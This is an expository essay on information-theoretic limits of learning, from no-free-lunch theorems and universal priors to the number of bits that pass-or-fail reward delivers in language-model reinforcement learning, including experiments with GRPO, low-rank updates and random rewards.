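Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate the difficulty with a function on the numbers 0 to 18. It gives 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and the task is to predict its value for 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit the data. Most people would choose *f*(*x*) = *x*, which gives 0. But *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), with arithmetic that wraps around after 18, fits equally well and gives 9. A preference for low powers of *x* would favour the first function, but it fails badly on a rule such as "round down to the nearest ten", which also seems simple.

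Any prior amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language, one that gives short codes to whatever the prior favours. The constant between languages matters little in the long run, but it can determine what a learner predicts from three examples. Past success cannot justify the choice of language without further assumptions. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem for learning from earlier problems, which shows that if every sequence of problems is equally likely, the problems already solved give no information about the next one.

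They propose to replace simplicity with *accessibility*. A hypothesis is accessible if someone who can use all the information already at hand can describe it briefly. For example, a reader who owns Hamlet can be given the play with the words "text of Hamlet", while anyone else needs the whole text. They prove that Solomonoff induction with access to this information does nearly as well as any other predictor, except to the extent that the other predictor's code already contains information about the data. This result is close to Ashby's view that selection better than chance needs information from somewhere. Their answer still favours short programs, and they acknowledge that several critics reject Solomonoff induction as a standard for good reasoning.

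### Opposite rewards

Even if we know the world is simple, we can infer very little from that about which actions it rewards. Any reward function *r* with values between 0 and 1 has an opposite, 1 − *r*, which gives the most reward where *r* gives the least. Adding one subtraction to a program for either function produces a program for the other, so their complexities differ by at most a constant *c*. For example, ordinary chess and a version in which the checkmated player wins are almost equally simple. The universal prior therefore makes one function at most about 2^*c* times as probable as the other, however complicated the rewards are. If *c* is 5 bits, this ratio is 32 to 1.

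Suppose a prior gives every environment the same weight as a twin with the same observations and opposite rewards. As in the mirror-image proof about corrupted rewards, an agent that never uses its rewards behaves identically in both, so on average it does no better than random action. Using the rewards can help, sometimes after a single step. For example, if one of two buttons always gives a reward and the other never does, the agent can tell which is which after one press.

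Reading the rules doesn't solve the problem, because the twin environment has the same rulebook, and there it is false. We trust rulebooks because we have some reason to think they usually match the rewards, and that reason is itself information about the rewards. So doing better than chance across such pairs depends on reward information, whatever its source.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal preferences

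An agent might instead try to learn what is rewarding by watching someone who already knows. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a preference for simplicity is not enough for this either. The paper describes a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and has to infer both parts from that.

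Someone who always orders tea may like tea and be good at getting it. The same behaviour fits a person who hates tea and always picks the worst option. In general, reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the complexity. Other explanations are even simpler:

- The person wants nothing and just follows a fixed rule.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
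- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always fails.

All three are close to the shortest possible explanation because they contain little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account also has to specify how strong each bias is, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect it to be longer, which they support with informal arguments and call a conjecture. Their proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since a language could be designed to give the right answer the shortest code.

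People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as rational, and that these assumptions did not come from observation alone.

A system can still imitate a person without information about what the person wants. For example, it can order tea whenever the person does. It needs that information only to do better than the person, or to act for them in situations where it can't predict what they would do.

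### Priors that keep an agent from learning

With enough data, a predictor recovers from a poor choice of language. When Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence that a program generates, changing the language changes the total number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that agents have no such guarantee. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed, which starts from a universal prior over environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI cannot be computed.

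Leike and Hutter show how to build a "dogmatic" prior around any policy. The prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Suppose this environment has 91% of the weight and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Departing from the policy can then be worth at most 0.09 on average, so the agent stays with the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from following it. While it stays, it can't distinguish the punishing environment from the normal one, so its belief in the punishment never changes.

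This can make the ideal agent do worse than chance. If the policy predicts every third binary digit correctly and gets the others wrong, the agent following it gets an average reward of ⅓ per digit, while random guessing would get ½. The prior is still universal, since it gives some weight to every environment that a program can generate. The programming language that defines it needs only four extra bits to run programs from the ordinary language.

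Leike and Hutter consider such languages unnatural, but they have no general definition of a natural one. An agent sees only the reward for the action it took, so a bad prior can stop it from trying the action that would prove the prior wrong. It can escape by also exploring actions it doesn't expect to be rewarded for, but this may require actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose it a lot of reward. A predictor doesn't face this choice, because it sees the right answer whatever it guessed.

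### Is general intelligence impossible?

Some researchers use the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that a truly general intelligence cannot exist. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) claims that no learner is general regardless of the tasks it faces, since doing well on some means doing badly on others. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the theorems to reject any definition of artificial general intelligence that covers every computable task. They don't regard humans as general either. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human chess player, is bad at chess by computer standards.

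Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

That fraction is tiny, but it is the wrong measure of general intelligence. Almost all possible functions have no pattern to learn, like records of coin tosses, and a system that failed on all of these could still do everything people want done. The theorems rule out a learner that beats the others on average over every possible world, but an intelligence that is general in the ordinary sense has to succeed only in this one. Whether one system can do that depends on how much structure real tasks share, which the theorems don't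 address.

The theorems also don't apply to at least one of the definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues reject. Shane Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure includes every computable environment but weights them by the universal prior, so the equal averages of the theorems don't carry over. Leike and Hutter's objection is more damaging to this measure, because it shows that an agent's score depends heavily on the choice of language.

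Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that, because resources are limited, a system that spreads its energy over many unrelated tasks will usually lose to one that concentrates on a few. This is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on the no-free-lunch theorems, and it is weaker where tasks have a lot in common and learning one helps with another. They propose aiming instead for a system that can learn to outperform humans at anything important that humans do, which would be general enough for most people who use the word "general".

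## How many bits it takes to find a working policy

We can measure how well a skilled system fits its environment with a simple counting argument, which gives the minimum number of bits a learner needs to find a working policy.

### The counting bound

Suppose that *N* environments are equally likely, only one of them is real, and each needs its own policy. The learner receives a message of *b* bits and then commits to a policy. A message of *b* bits can take at most 2ᵇ different forms. If the learner responds to each form with one policy, it can end up with at most 2ᵇ different policies, and each of these works in only one environment. The learner therefore succeeds in at most 2ᵇ of the *N* environments:

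probability of success ≤ 2ᵇ / *N*.

As in the no-free-lunch theorem for search, randomising doesn't help.

For the lock with 20 left-or-right choices, *N* is 2²⁰. A learner given ten bits has at most a 2¹⁰/2²⁰ chance of opening it, or one in 1,024. A learner who is told the first ten choices and guesses the rest has exactly this chance. Each further bit doubles the maximum, so 19 bits give a chance of at most one half.

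The proof doesn't depend on where the message came from, so the same limit applies to ten bits from rewards, half a demonstration, a programmer or a genome.

The bound also covers a learner who gets the message by trial and error. It then depends on how many different records of feedback the learner could end up with. For up to ten attempts at a lock that only opens or stays shut, there are 11 possible records, because the lock either opens on one of the ten attempts or never opens. A learner who must then name the right sequence succeeds with a probability of at most 11 in 1,048,576.

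### Easier targets and better starting points

Fewer bits are needed if many policies work. If each policy works in *K* of the *N* environments, the bound becomes 2ᵇ*K*/*N*, and guaranteeing success takes at least log₂(*N*/*K*) bits. Here log₂ is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to the number in brackets. A worn lock that still opens with up to five wrong choices accepts 21,700 sequences. A random guess then succeeds about 2% of the time, and the minimum falls from 20 bits to 5.6.

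A good prior also reduces the requirement, and a bad one raises it. Learning a fact that seemed as likely to be false as true can at most double the probability the learner gives the right sequence. If that probability starts at *w*, the learner needs at least log₂(1/*w*) such facts to become certain. This minimum is four if *w* is 1/16 and about 30 if *w* is one in a billion, which is ten more than a learner with no preference between sequences would need.

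A prior can't favour every lock, though. Its probabilities for the sequences add up to 1, so the right sequence gets 1/*N* on average over all possible locks. At most one sequence in 1,024 can get 1,024 times that average. *The Famine of Forte* (Montañez, 2016) proves more generally that a fixed search algorithm has an advantage of *b* bits over random search on at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of all problems. An advantage of *b* bits means that each try is 2ᵇ times as likely to succeed.

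This result limits how many problems an algorithm suits, but not how often those problems occur. Montañez presents it as an answer to critics who object that real problems are not all equally likely, since the favourable problems are few however likely each one is. But those few could still make up most of the problems that occur in the real world.

### Montañez's bound on search

The counting bound uses the number of possible messages, which can be much larger than the average amount of information suggests. Suppose a friend who knows the combination tosses a coin, tells the learner the whole sequence if it lands heads, and says nothing if it lands tails. The learner gets ten bits on average but opens the lock half the time, far more often than one time in 1,024. The counting bound still holds because the friend has more than a million possible messages.

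*Mutual information* is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another on average. Montañez proves a bound that uses it:

*q* ≤ (*I*(*T*; *F*) + *D* + 1) / *I*_Ω.

The terms have the following meanings:

- *T* is the target, a set of *k* successful candidates in a finite search space Ω with |Ω| candidates in total.
- *F* is the information resource, such as training data or a function that scores candidates. The searcher learns about the target only through *F*.
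- *q* is the average probability that a single try hits the target.
- *I*(*T*; *F*) is the mutual information between the target and the resource.
- *D* measures how predictable the target is before the search, in bits. It is zero if all targets of size *k* are equally likely.
- *I*_Ω is log₂(|Ω|/*k*), the difficulty of the search for someone with no information.
- The 1 is an upper limit on the contribution of luck.

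With the friend's coin, *I*(*T*; *F*) is 10, *D* is 0 and *I*_Ω is 20, so the bound is 11/20, or 55%. The true figure is 50%.

The proof bounds how much the searcher's choice reveals about the target. A choice that hits the target with probability *q* must reveal about *q* × *I*_Ω bits, minus whatever was predictable in advance and up to one bit for the uncertainty about whether it hit. The searcher makes the choice using *F*, so the choice can't reveal more about the target than *F* does.

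In one of Montañez's examples, a learner labels 100 test cases yes or no and succeeds if it gets fewer than ten wrong. About one in 2⁵⁹ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings meets that standard, so the difficulty is 59 bits. If the training data contain 20 bits about the target, the learner succeeds at most 21/59 of the time, or about 36%.

The bound applies to the average try, so it doesn't limit the chance of succeeding at least once in a long search. Someone who tries all 1,048,576 sequences is certain to open the lock, although the average try has a chance of less than one in a million. The bound is also uninformative for easy problems, because if half of all candidates are successful, *I*_Ω is 1 and the bound is at least 100%. Finally, the bound is only an upper limit, and a searcher with all the information may still fall short of it by being unable to work out what follows from that information.

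### Information about the current state

A learner who has found a working policy may still need information to use it, because the right action can depend on the state of the environment. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, study this with *entropy*, which measures uncertainty about a system's state in bits. They prove that

Δ*H*_closed ≤ Δ*H*_open + *I*(*X*; *C*).

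Here Δ*H*_closed is how much a controller reduces the system's entropy when it can observe the system, and Δ*H*_open is the largest reduction possible without observing. *I*(*X*; *C*) is the mutual information between the system's starting state *X* and the controller's action *C*. Each observed bit therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. The controller can't change the odds without looking at the switch, but if it looks, it can always make sure the switch ends up off, so one observed bit removes one bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, it supplies 0.53 bits, and a controller that acts on its reading removes 0.53 bits. A controller with an "off" button wouldn't need to look, so the amount of information needed also depends on the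 available actions.

The controller could always flip the switch, never flip it, flip it only if it is on, or flip it only if it is off. Of these four policies, only flipping the switch when it is on always leaves it off, so finding the right policy takes two bits. Each use of the policy then takes one more bit, from the sensor.

A controller needs new information for as long as it keeps an unstable system under control. Touchette and Lloyd apply their bound to a chaotic system, where small differences in the starting state grow at every step. If uncertainty about the state at least doubles with each step whatever the controller does, the controller needs at least one bit per step to keep the system in a small region. The claim that information must keep arriving is correct for such systems, but the information can come from observation alone, without any reward.

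*Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, concludes that a policy must be using information about the environment's state if it reduces entropy by more than any policy could without observing. However, a policy can reduce entropy without succeeding. A switch that always ends up on has no entropy, even if its owner wanted it off. Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite for control. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a broader class of cost functions.

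### How much one observed bit can unlock

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, conjectured that when a controller steers towards a goal, observing one more bit never adds more than one bit of optimisation. He measured optimisation by giving the controller a random goal, written as a long string of bits, and counting how many bits about the goal someone else could learn by seeing only the outcome. For the switch, this is zero if the controller can't look and one bit if it can.

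The conjecture is false. One counterexample is a panel of a million switches that works only after the controller enters a 50-bit password. A controller that has to guess the password can convey about a billionth of a bit on average. If it can read the password first, it can set all the switches and convey a million bits. Each of the 50 observed bits therefore adds about 20,000 bits of optimisation on average.

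This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd. Their *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* defines Δ*H*_open as the best result possible without observation across all starting distributions. These include distributions in which the password is already certain, so the limit is very loose here.

It doesn't contradict the counting bound either. The controller already had the million bits that specify how to set the switches, because they were in its goal. The password provided only access, and its 50 bits raised the chance of getting in from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 1, as the bound allows. A short prompt that brings out a latent skill in a language model is similar, because most of the information is already in the model.

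*Do-Divergence* gives a related bound for agents whose actions depend on what they observe. Suppose one agent always succeeds, and another chooses each action just as often but ignores its observations. If the second agent succeeds with probability *q*₀, the bound implies that the first agent's actions must contain at least log₂(1/*q*₀) bits about what it observed. If the task is to enter a random 50-bit password, *q*₀ is 2⁻⁵⁰, so the minimum is 50 bits.

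### From bits to attempts

A learner that must find a policy by trial usually gets much less than one bit per attempt. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) calculates how many attempts finding one can take. Its environments have *S* situations and *A* actions, and each attempt lasts *H* steps. The learner chooses how long to wait, follows a branching path and takes a final action. This leads either to a good state, which gives rewards until the attempt ends, or to a bad state, which gives none. The chance of reaching the good state is 50%, except that one combination of waiting time, path and final action can make it slightly higher.

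Consider any method that reliably finds a nearly optimal policy in all such environments. "Nearly optimal" means that the expected total reward is within *ε* of the maximum, and "reliably" means with a failure probability of at most *δ*. If the attempts are long enough for the agent to reach the end of a path, there is an environment in which the method needs on average at least

*H*³*SA* ln(1/*δ*) / (3456 *ε*²)

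attempts, where ln is the natural logarithm. One factor of *HSA* comes from the number of combinations to test, which is roughly proportional to it. The rest comes from noise. Even the best combination often leads to the bad state, so the agent must try each one many times. In the same way, a toss of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time gives only about 0.007 bits of evidence, on average, that the coin isn't fair.

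For example, with 30 steps, 88 situations, four actions, *ε* = 1 and a failure probability of 1%, the minimum is more than 12,600 attempts. But there are only 2,560 combinations, so someone who knew the best one could pass it on in 12 binary digits.

The agent sees whether it has reached the good state or the bad one, so the rewards tell it nothing more. The minimum would be the same if it learned the outcome from observation alone. This is a worst-case result, and real tasks may be much easier. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues cite an algorithm that needs a number of attempts of the same order as this minimum. They show that, in the worst case, an agent's total regret over *T* attempts is at least proportional to √(*H*³*SAT*). *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the same limit, counted in steps instead of attempts, and reports that several recent algorithms reach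 it.

### Why sparse rewards make long tasks so expensive

If the number of situations stays the same, doubling the length of the task multiplies this minimum by eight. But in many tasks, each sequence of actions leads to a different situation, so the number of situations grows exponentially with length. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues show that *A*^(*H*/3 − 2) then replaces *S* in the formula, with a different constant. With four actions, going from 30 steps to 60 makes the minimum more than eight million times larger.

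For example, going from 20 choices to 40 on the lock only doubles the number of bits the learner needs. But if the only feedback is whether the lock opens, the average number of attempts rises from about half a million to about 550 billion. With 20 choices, the first attempt provides about 20 millionths of a bit on average, most of it from the tiny chance that it succeeds. With 40 choices, it provides about 40 trillionths of a bit, which is about half a million times less.

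If a display shows the first wrong step, an attempt provides about two bits at either length. The average number of attempts then rises only from 11 to 21. The silent lock takes so many attempts because its single reward depends on every choice being right, so a failure doesn't show which choice was wrong.

A learner that starts with a good policy needs far fewer attempts, even if the reward is just as sparse. Suppose a learner has a 90% chance of getting each choice right, independently of the others. It opens the 20-choice lock about once in eight attempts and the 40-choice lock about once in 68. The number of attempts still grows exponentially with the number of choices, but much more slowly than for a learner that guesses. For the 20-choice lock, the starting policy already contains about 17 of the 20 bits, so the learner lacks only about three.

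## How much information reward training delivers

Language models begin reward training with this kind of head start. Developers first train a *base model* to predict text, which leaves it able to solve some problems some of the time. *Reward training*, or reinforcement learning, then makes rewarded answers more likely. The reward is often a single pass or fail at the end of an answer thousands of words long, so it provides very little information relative to the answer's length.

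### Training by policy gradient

A language model writes one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a random draw picks the next one. These probabilities are the model's policy. *Policy-gradient* training adjusts them by repeating the following steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
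2. A program or a judge scores each answer.
3. The training algorithm subtracts the average score for that question from each score. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. The algorithm changes the model's parameters slightly, so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely, token by token, and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.
5. The updated model moves on to the next questions.

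Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average score is 0.25, so the right answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect. A popular version called GRPO also divides each advantage by the spread of the scores. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) ran GRPO for 300 rounds, with eight questions per round and eight answers per question, for a total of 19,200 answers.

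The method rests on an identity. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the model gives the answer *y*, and *R*(*y*) the reward for that answer. The gradient of the expected reward, meaning the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest, is

∇ Σ_y π(*y*) *R*(*y*) = Σ_y π(*y*) · *R*(*y*) · ∇ log π(*y*).

The right-hand side is an average over answers the model writes, so the algorithm can estimate it from samples. For each sampled answer, it multiplies ∇ log π(*y*), the change that would make the answer more likely, by the answer's reward. This requires no information about how the answers are scored. Subtracting the average reward makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected direction.

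The algorithm gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If an answer includes useless steps but still ends with the right number, the update makes those steps more likely too. *STRIDE* (2026) points out that when a language model's answer fails, the fail doesn't show where the mistake was. The algorithm can separate useful steps from useless ones only by averaging over many answers.

### Measured and judged reward

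A *measured* reward records what happened, for example whether a program passed a test. A *judged* reward is the opinion of a person or another model. This is close to tailcalled's distinction between evaluating an outcome and evaluating an action.

A measured reward can provide information that nobody had before. Sometimes neither the programmer nor the model knows whether code is fast enough until it runs. A judge who hasn't seen the outcome can pass on only what they already know about it. If a reviewer wrongly believes that some code is safe, their score passes on the mistake.

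Developers often train a model of people's preferences and use its scores as the reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that such a learned reward contains no more bits about the true reward than the data it was trained on. If the data consist of 1,000 choices between two options, the limit is 1,000 bits, however many answers the learned reward then scores.

A program grades mathematics problems without relying on opinion, by comparing the model's final answer with a key, but somebody had to solve the problems to write the key. In Chaudhry's experiment, the questions were counting puzzles and a program worked out the answers instead. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) notes that a pass shows the checker accepted the final answer, not that the reasoning was valid.

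### The bits in a pass or fail

The *pass rate* *p* is the share of a model's attempts at a task that succeed. An outcome provides more information the less likely it was, so a pass provides log₂(1/*p*) bits and a fail log₂(1/(1 − *p*)) bits. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average per attempt:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

| Pass rate | Bits from a pass | Bits from a fail | Average bits per attempt |
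|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0145 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12.5% | 3 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.0145 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 2²⁰ | 20 | 0.0000014 | 0.00002 |

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) proves that the average information per attempt is highest at a 50% pass rate. A task the model nearly always passes gives as little information as one it nearly always fails. The last row shows the 20-choice lock, where the only feedback is whether it opens. A model that starts at that pass rate needs about 49,000 attempts to get one bit, so reward training depends on a base model that already succeeds occasionally.

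These figures are upper limits. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an AI company, explains why a model can't get around them. One update may change billions of parameters, which looks like a lot of information. But the update is the product of ∇ log π(*y*), which depends only on the answer the model wrote, and the advantage, which is a single number. If *G* is the update, *R* the unknown reward function and *A* the advantage, then

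*I*(*G*; *R* | history) ≤ *H*(*A*).

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the update and the reward function, given everything that came before. The reward function affects the update only through *A*, so the update can't contain more information about the reward function than *A* does.

Scoring several answers to one question often provides less information than the table suggests, because the answers overlap. Suppose eight answers end in only three different numbers, and only one number can be right. Either one of the three is right or none is, so the scores can come out in only four ways and provide at most two bits instead of eight.

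### Comparison with text prediction

A base model in training sees the actual next token after every prediction. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates how much information each token provides. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, the most a model can learn from one token. Once the model knows how common each token is, the figure falls to about 11 bits. The essay estimates about three bits for most of training, when the model can predict a good deal from context.

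For reward training, the essay assumes that a long chain of reasoning runs to more than 10,000 tokens and earns one pass or fail, which gives at most one bit. That is less than 0.0001 bits per token, or about 1/30,000 of three bits per token. An AI agent on a task that takes a person an hour or two might write a million tokens before getting a score, which would make the gap a hundred times larger.

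Reward compares even less well with seeing the answer when the pass rate is low. Suppose an untrained model must pick the next token from 100,000 equally likely ones. Seeing the right token provides 16.6 bits. Guessing a token and learning only whether it was right provides 0.00018 bits on average, about 90,000 times less, even though each attempt is only one token long. The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes 60 small training runs in which a model had to memorise a number between 1 and *N*. As with the lock, it reports that the number of attempts grew with *N* when the model learned only whether it was right, but not when it saw the number.

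On average, seeing the right answer provides at least as much information as a pass or fail, because anyone who sees the answer also knows whether the guess was right. Suppose three answers have probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼. Seeing the right one provides 1.5 bits on average. If the model guesses according to these probabilities and gets a pass or fail, the average is 0.91 bits. With only two possible answers, the two kinds of feedback are equally informative. Comparing log₂(1/*p*), the surprise at seeing the right answer, with *H*(*p*) can wrongly suggest that the reward provides more. At a pass rate of 90% the figures are 0.15 and 0.47 bits, but the first covers only the cases where the right answer is the one the model thought 90% likely, while the second averages over passes and fails.

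Counting bits per token also exaggerates how much a worked solution teaches about the task. Specifying its exact wording may take thousands of bits, but most of these concern phrasing. If one in 1,000 of the model's own attempts would pass, a correct solution of any length provides, on simple assumptions, about ten bits of information about which answers pass. An average scored attempt provides only about 0.01 bits. But if developers find the solution by sampling from the model, they need about 1,000 attempts to get those ten bits, which is also about 0.01 bits per attempt.

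Reward training in general can also deliver more than one bit per attempt. The lock's display in the first section gave a score for partial success, and a program can score each step of a task. Oxford AIGI accepts that richer scores could help but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from each one. Thinking Machines applies the one-bit limit only to policy-gradient methods, and adds that an algorithm that also learns to predict its observations could get much more from each attempt.

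The size of the gap doesn't show that reward training will soon stop producing gains, either. If reward training always needs 10,000 times as much computing power as text prediction for the same information, the computing power needed for every gain is multiplied by the same factor. Returns diminish faster only if the ratio rises during training, as it does when harder tasks require longer answers.

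The essay includes the caveat that some bits are more valuable than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment is worth very little. The essay suggests that a shortage of bits will limit the breadth of what models learn. Reward training would make them very good at the tasks developers choose, but produce fewer unexpected skills than text prediction did.

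### How small an update can be

If reward training provides few bits, a small change to the model should be enough to store them. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. LoRA corrects each large table of numbers in the network by adding the product of two much thinner tables, whose width is called the *rank*. At rank 1, the smallest possible, LoRA adds about three million parameters to the eight billion in Llama-3.1-8B.

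In *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token, low-rank corrections did worse than training all the parameters once the data exceeded their capacity. In reward training on two sets of mathematics problems, a rank-1 correction did as well as training all eight billion parameters, within experimental noise.

One of these runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so the scores contained at most 320,000 bits. The article cites evidence that networks can store about two bits per parameter, so the rank-1 correction could hold about six million bits. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million scored answers, which is less than a megabyte of information at one bit per answer.

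The experiment is consistent with the bit count but is a weak test of it. The smallest correction could hold almost 20 times as much information as the scores could provide, so its success doesn't show how many bits the model absorbed.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses fixed random matrices and trains only a few numbers that determine how much of each matrix to add. Many parts of the network can share the same numbers. With reward training of just 13 numbers, stored in 26 bytes, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K, a test of school math problems. With supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers, it reached 83%.

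How impressive this is depends on the starting point, for which the paper gives two figures. The text says that the untrained model scores 76%, but the table of results says 88.2%:

| Method and number of parameters | Accuracy | Gain from 76% | Gain from 88.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward training, 13 | 91% | 15 points | 2.8 points |
| Reward training, 120 | 95% | 19 points | 6.8 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 13 | 83% | 7 points | −5.2 points |
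| Supervised fine-tuning, 120 | 84% | 8 points | −4.2 points |

If the lower starting figure is correct, both methods help; if the higher one is correct, supervised fine-tuning makes the model worse. The results table also lists 76.0% for a smaller model with three billion parameters, so the figure in the text may come from the wrong row, or the model may have been tested differently. In the same table, a 13-parameter model trained on harder problems scores 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points.

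The evidence for tiny updates extends beyond GSM8K. Across six mathematics tests, the model averaged 40.3% before training, 50.1% after training 13 parameters, and 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion. Training 13 parameters therefore produced about two thirds of the full gain, and training 196 produced 87% of it.

Twenty-six bytes are 208 bits. On GSM8K, the researchers trained the model on 7,500 problems three times over, with four answers per problem each time, which makes 90,000 scores. Anyone with the original model and the random matrices could rebuild the trained model from the 208 bits, so whatever it learned from the scores must fit into those bits, apart from a few bits for the researchers' choice among seven learning rates. The one-bit ceiling on each score therefore did not limit what this model learned.

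The 208 bits may have worked like the 50-bit password for the million switches. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the mathematical knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they note that Qwen may already have been trained on similar problems. Thinking Machines avoided Qwen in its main experiments for that reason.

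Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports similar compression in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The researchers shrank what a four-billion-parameter model had gained from reward training to a few kilobytes. They could then prove that, in all four areas, the compressed model would answer new questions of the same kind more accurately than the model had before reward training. To find these small updates, they first trained a large update by reward, then used the resulting model as a teacher for the small one. Training the small update directly by reward lowered the guaranteed accuracy by about 15% on average, so an update large enough to store a skill may still be too small to learn it that way.

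### Few bits about the right task

One explanation for these results is that reward provides few bits, but all of them concern the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to it. Reward training should then make fast progress on a narrow task if the base model is already close to succeeding, and very little progress if the model has almost everything to learn. Morris and colleagues similarly hypothesize that a model trained on worked solutions has to learn all their features, because it isn't shown which ones matter. In reward training, they suggest, useful features go together with high scores, and the effects of the others cancel out over many samples.

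A direct test is to keep the number of scores the same but change whether they depend on correctness. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared rewards for correct answers with random rewards, which they proved provide zero bits about correctness. They applied both kinds to published copies of the language model OLMo-2 from different stages of its training. A copy from the end of its main training on text scored 2.5% on arithmetic problems. Rewards for correct answers raised this score by an average of 79.5 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 4.3.

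Chaudhry ran a similar comparison on the counting puzzles, where the base model scored 67.3%. Accuracy rose to 78.7% with rewards for correct answers, but fell to 63.7% with rewards for stating an answer in the right format and to 47.7% with random rewards. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

The prediction about weak starting points also holds up. A very early version of OLMo-2 gained only 0.4 points from correct rewards. Game-playing agents that learn from reward alone have likewise typically needed enormous amounts of play. But the number of bits per attempt can't be the whole reason. Mao and colleagues found two versions of OLMo-2 that both scored 3.5% before reward training, a pass rate at which each attempt provides about 0.22 bits. In their best runs, one version reached 8.5% and the other 55%. What each version had learned earlier made a large difference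 to how much it improved with the same kind of feedback.

Random rewards sometimes work as well, which the explanation doesn't predict. They raised the score of a slightly later version of OLMo-2, which had started training on more specialised text, by 26.8 points on average. Four of its eight runs rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%. The effect varied widely across 12 versions from this stage, from an average loss of 11.8 points to this average gain of 26.8. The wording of the prompt seems to matter. When the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, one version still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. It never passed 23% without the instruction.

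A higher score after reward training therefore doesn't prove that the reward supplied the information. Mao and colleagues saw the same dependence on the instruction in Qwen2.5-7B, a close relative of the model in the 13-parameter experiment, so part of the gain in that experiment might not have needed correct rewards.

The hardest case to settle is supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers. Developers sample answers from the model and keep the correct ones. This uses the same pass-or-fail scores as reward training, but the model learns to predict every token of the answers they kept. If irrelevant tokens obscure the useful signal, this method should do worse than reward training.

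The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning on correct answers works as well as reward training. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that such fine-tuning matched or beat PPO, a more complicated form of reward training. It attributes most of GRPO's benefit to ignoring questions on which all answers are right or all are wrong. Chaudhry found that GRPO did clearly better than fine-tuning on correct answers. On a mixture of easy and hard puzzles, with 19,200 sampled answers for each method, GRPO reached 78.8% and fine-tuning 69.6%. Chaudhry tried nine settings for fine-tuning and only one for GRPO, so poorly chosen settings are unlikely to explain the gap. Keeping only the puzzles that the base model sometimes solved didn't improve the fine-tuning results, which counts against the idea that GRPO's advantage comes from ignoring the other puzzles.

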